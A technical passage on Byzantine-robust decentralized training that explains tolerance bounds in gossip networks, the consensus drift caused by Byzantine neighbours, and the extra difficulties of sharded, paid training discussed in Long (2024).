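In a fully connected network with links of weight 1, μ equals the number of honest participants and b the number of Byzantine ones. With ρ = 1, the condition requires more than twice as many honest participants as Byzantine ones. This is the familiar limit of one third, so at most 33 of 100 participants can be Byzantine. Gaucher and colleagues prove that the limit carries over to sparse networks, so once b is too large compared with μ, no algorithm can guarantee progress for every network with those values.

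They also describe a practical rule with ρ = 2, for which the proof requires μ > 4b. In a fully connected network of 100 participants, this allows up to 19 to be Byzantine. The limit is much tighter in a ring of ten honest participants, where μ is about 0.38. Adding one Byzantine neighbour with a link of weight 1 makes b equal to 1, which is far too large for either version of the condition.

These limits are harder to use than an assumed count because both μ and b depend on where the Byzantine participants are, which nobody knows in advance. Ten compromised machines that might be harmless when scattered could be decisive if they sit around a bottleneck.

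Repeated averaging also has a cost that a server avoids. Each round brings honest participants closer together, but it lets Byzantine neighbours move the value on which they agree. Let q be 2ρb/μ and let γ be μ divided by the largest corresponding value of the ratio above. Gaucher and colleagues limit the total squared shift to

4q / (γ(1 − q)²)

times the initial variance. With q = 0.1 and γ = 0.5, this is about 0.99. Participants could thus end in perfect agreement on a value about one standard deviation from the honest mean.

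### When no participant holds the whole model

All the methods so far assume that every participant can compute an update for the whole model. The largest models don't fit on one ordinary machine, so participants have to divide the model as well as the data. In one common arrangement, each machine holds a few layers, passes its intermediate results to the machine with the next layers, and later receives gradients back from it.

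Long (2024), in *Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem*, argues for training very large models this way over the internet, with participants earning part-ownership for their work. He reviews existing defences, including the protocol of Gorbunov and colleagues, and concludes that they "do not generalize to sharded training", where the model is divided.

Splitting the model changes what a Byzantine participant can damage. It can send a false gradient for one layer, which affects that layer's update, but a robust rule could compare that update with others. It can also send a false intermediate result to the next machine, which then computes a misleading gradient from it. A machine can therefore follow every instruction and be counted as honest, yet still produce an unsound update.

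Dividing a model among participants also leaves fewer updates to compare for each part. If 64 participants divide a model into eight parts, with eight participants for each part, four Byzantine participants in one group are enough to remove its honest majority. If 16 of the 64 are Byzantine and the groups are assigned at random, each group has about a 10% chance of including at least four of them. One failed group can spoil the whole model, because every example passes through all eight parts. The assumed bound must therefore hold in each group, as it must in each neighbourhood of a gossip network.

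Spot checks also become harder, because a validator who holds only one part of the model can't recompute a gradient from the training examples alone. They would also need the intermediate results that the checked machine received, and someone would have to confirm that those were correct. Long's proposal makes this restriction permanent. Participants must never be able to assemble the full set of weights, because they could then run the model elsewhere and shares in it would lose their value.

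Earlier internet-wide projects mostly avoided these problems by trusting their contributors. Long describes a 2021 project in which volunteers trained a language model with 72.5 million parameters in 22 days. The organisers admitted people from an approved list and assumed that all their gradients were correct. A later experiment trained a billion-parameter model split across machines and could replace machines that failed, but it also assumed that nobody was malicious.

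Payment makes such trust more difficult, since a participant can profit by returning invented numbers instead of doing the computation. Long therefore wants each participant to send a proof that it did the work. Producing and checking the proof would have to take little computation compared with the gradient, and the proof would have to be much smaller than the gradient, or it would cancel out the savings in communication. It would show only that a machine performed the right calculation on the inputs it received, so the system would also need proofs for the earlier parts of the model.
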